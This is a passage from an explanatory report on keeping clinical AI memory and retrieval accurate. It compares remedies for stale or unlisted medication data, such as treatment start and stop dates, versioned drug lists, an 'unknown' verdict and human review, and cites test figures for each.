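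The gate covers only test results so far, and work on medications is still in progress. Yoon and colleagues do not report how many results the gate wrongly held back. They report that PIA recognised 89.1% of the statements it should have kept from 20 invented users, but that figure measures an earlier step, in which a language model decides whether a message contains anything worth storing. The dictionary also has gaps and mistakes. Only two-thirds of the stored results had a normal range, and one of the listed names for the blood sugar test was a unit of measurement.

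### Which remedy fixes which error

The remedies solve different problems, as the warfarin case and the 1,000 drug claims show.

| Remedy | Old warfarin entry | 49 true claims with unlisted drugs | 15 false claims with listed drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and stop dates for each drug | Caught if someone recorded the stop date | No effect | Only drugs that the patient used to take |
| Current list with a version number | No effect | Fewer false flags | No effect |
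| "Unknown" verdict | Helps if the stop date is missing | Stay in the note with a mark | No effect |
| Human review of unmatched names | No effect | Confirmed and added to the list | No effect |

Start and stop dates are the most useful remedy for medication lists, but they take the most work because clinicians have to record when a treatment ends. Sorting retrieved documents by age is easier but less reliable. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the share of correct answers that models abandoned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when documents were sorted using the right dates. Wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top.

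Version numbers mainly help after something has gone wrong. If a hospital knows which notes it checked with the October 2025 list, it can recheck them when the December list arrives. However, *BELB* (2023), a test of programs that link medical terms to databases, notes that several databases keep no earlier versions, so researchers often can't recover the one that a system used. Keeping versions separate can also improve retrieval. In a test on non-clinical documents, *VersionRAG* (2025), which searches documents that exist in several editions, answered 90% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

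With an "unknown" verdict, all 49 true claims in the example would stay in the notes, and the clinician would see 54 marks. Checking them at 30 seconds each would take 27 minutes per 1,000 claims. If the same few drugs account for most of the marks, adding their names to the list would make the next batch much quicker to check. The reviewer should confirm that the drug exists and that the patient takes it.
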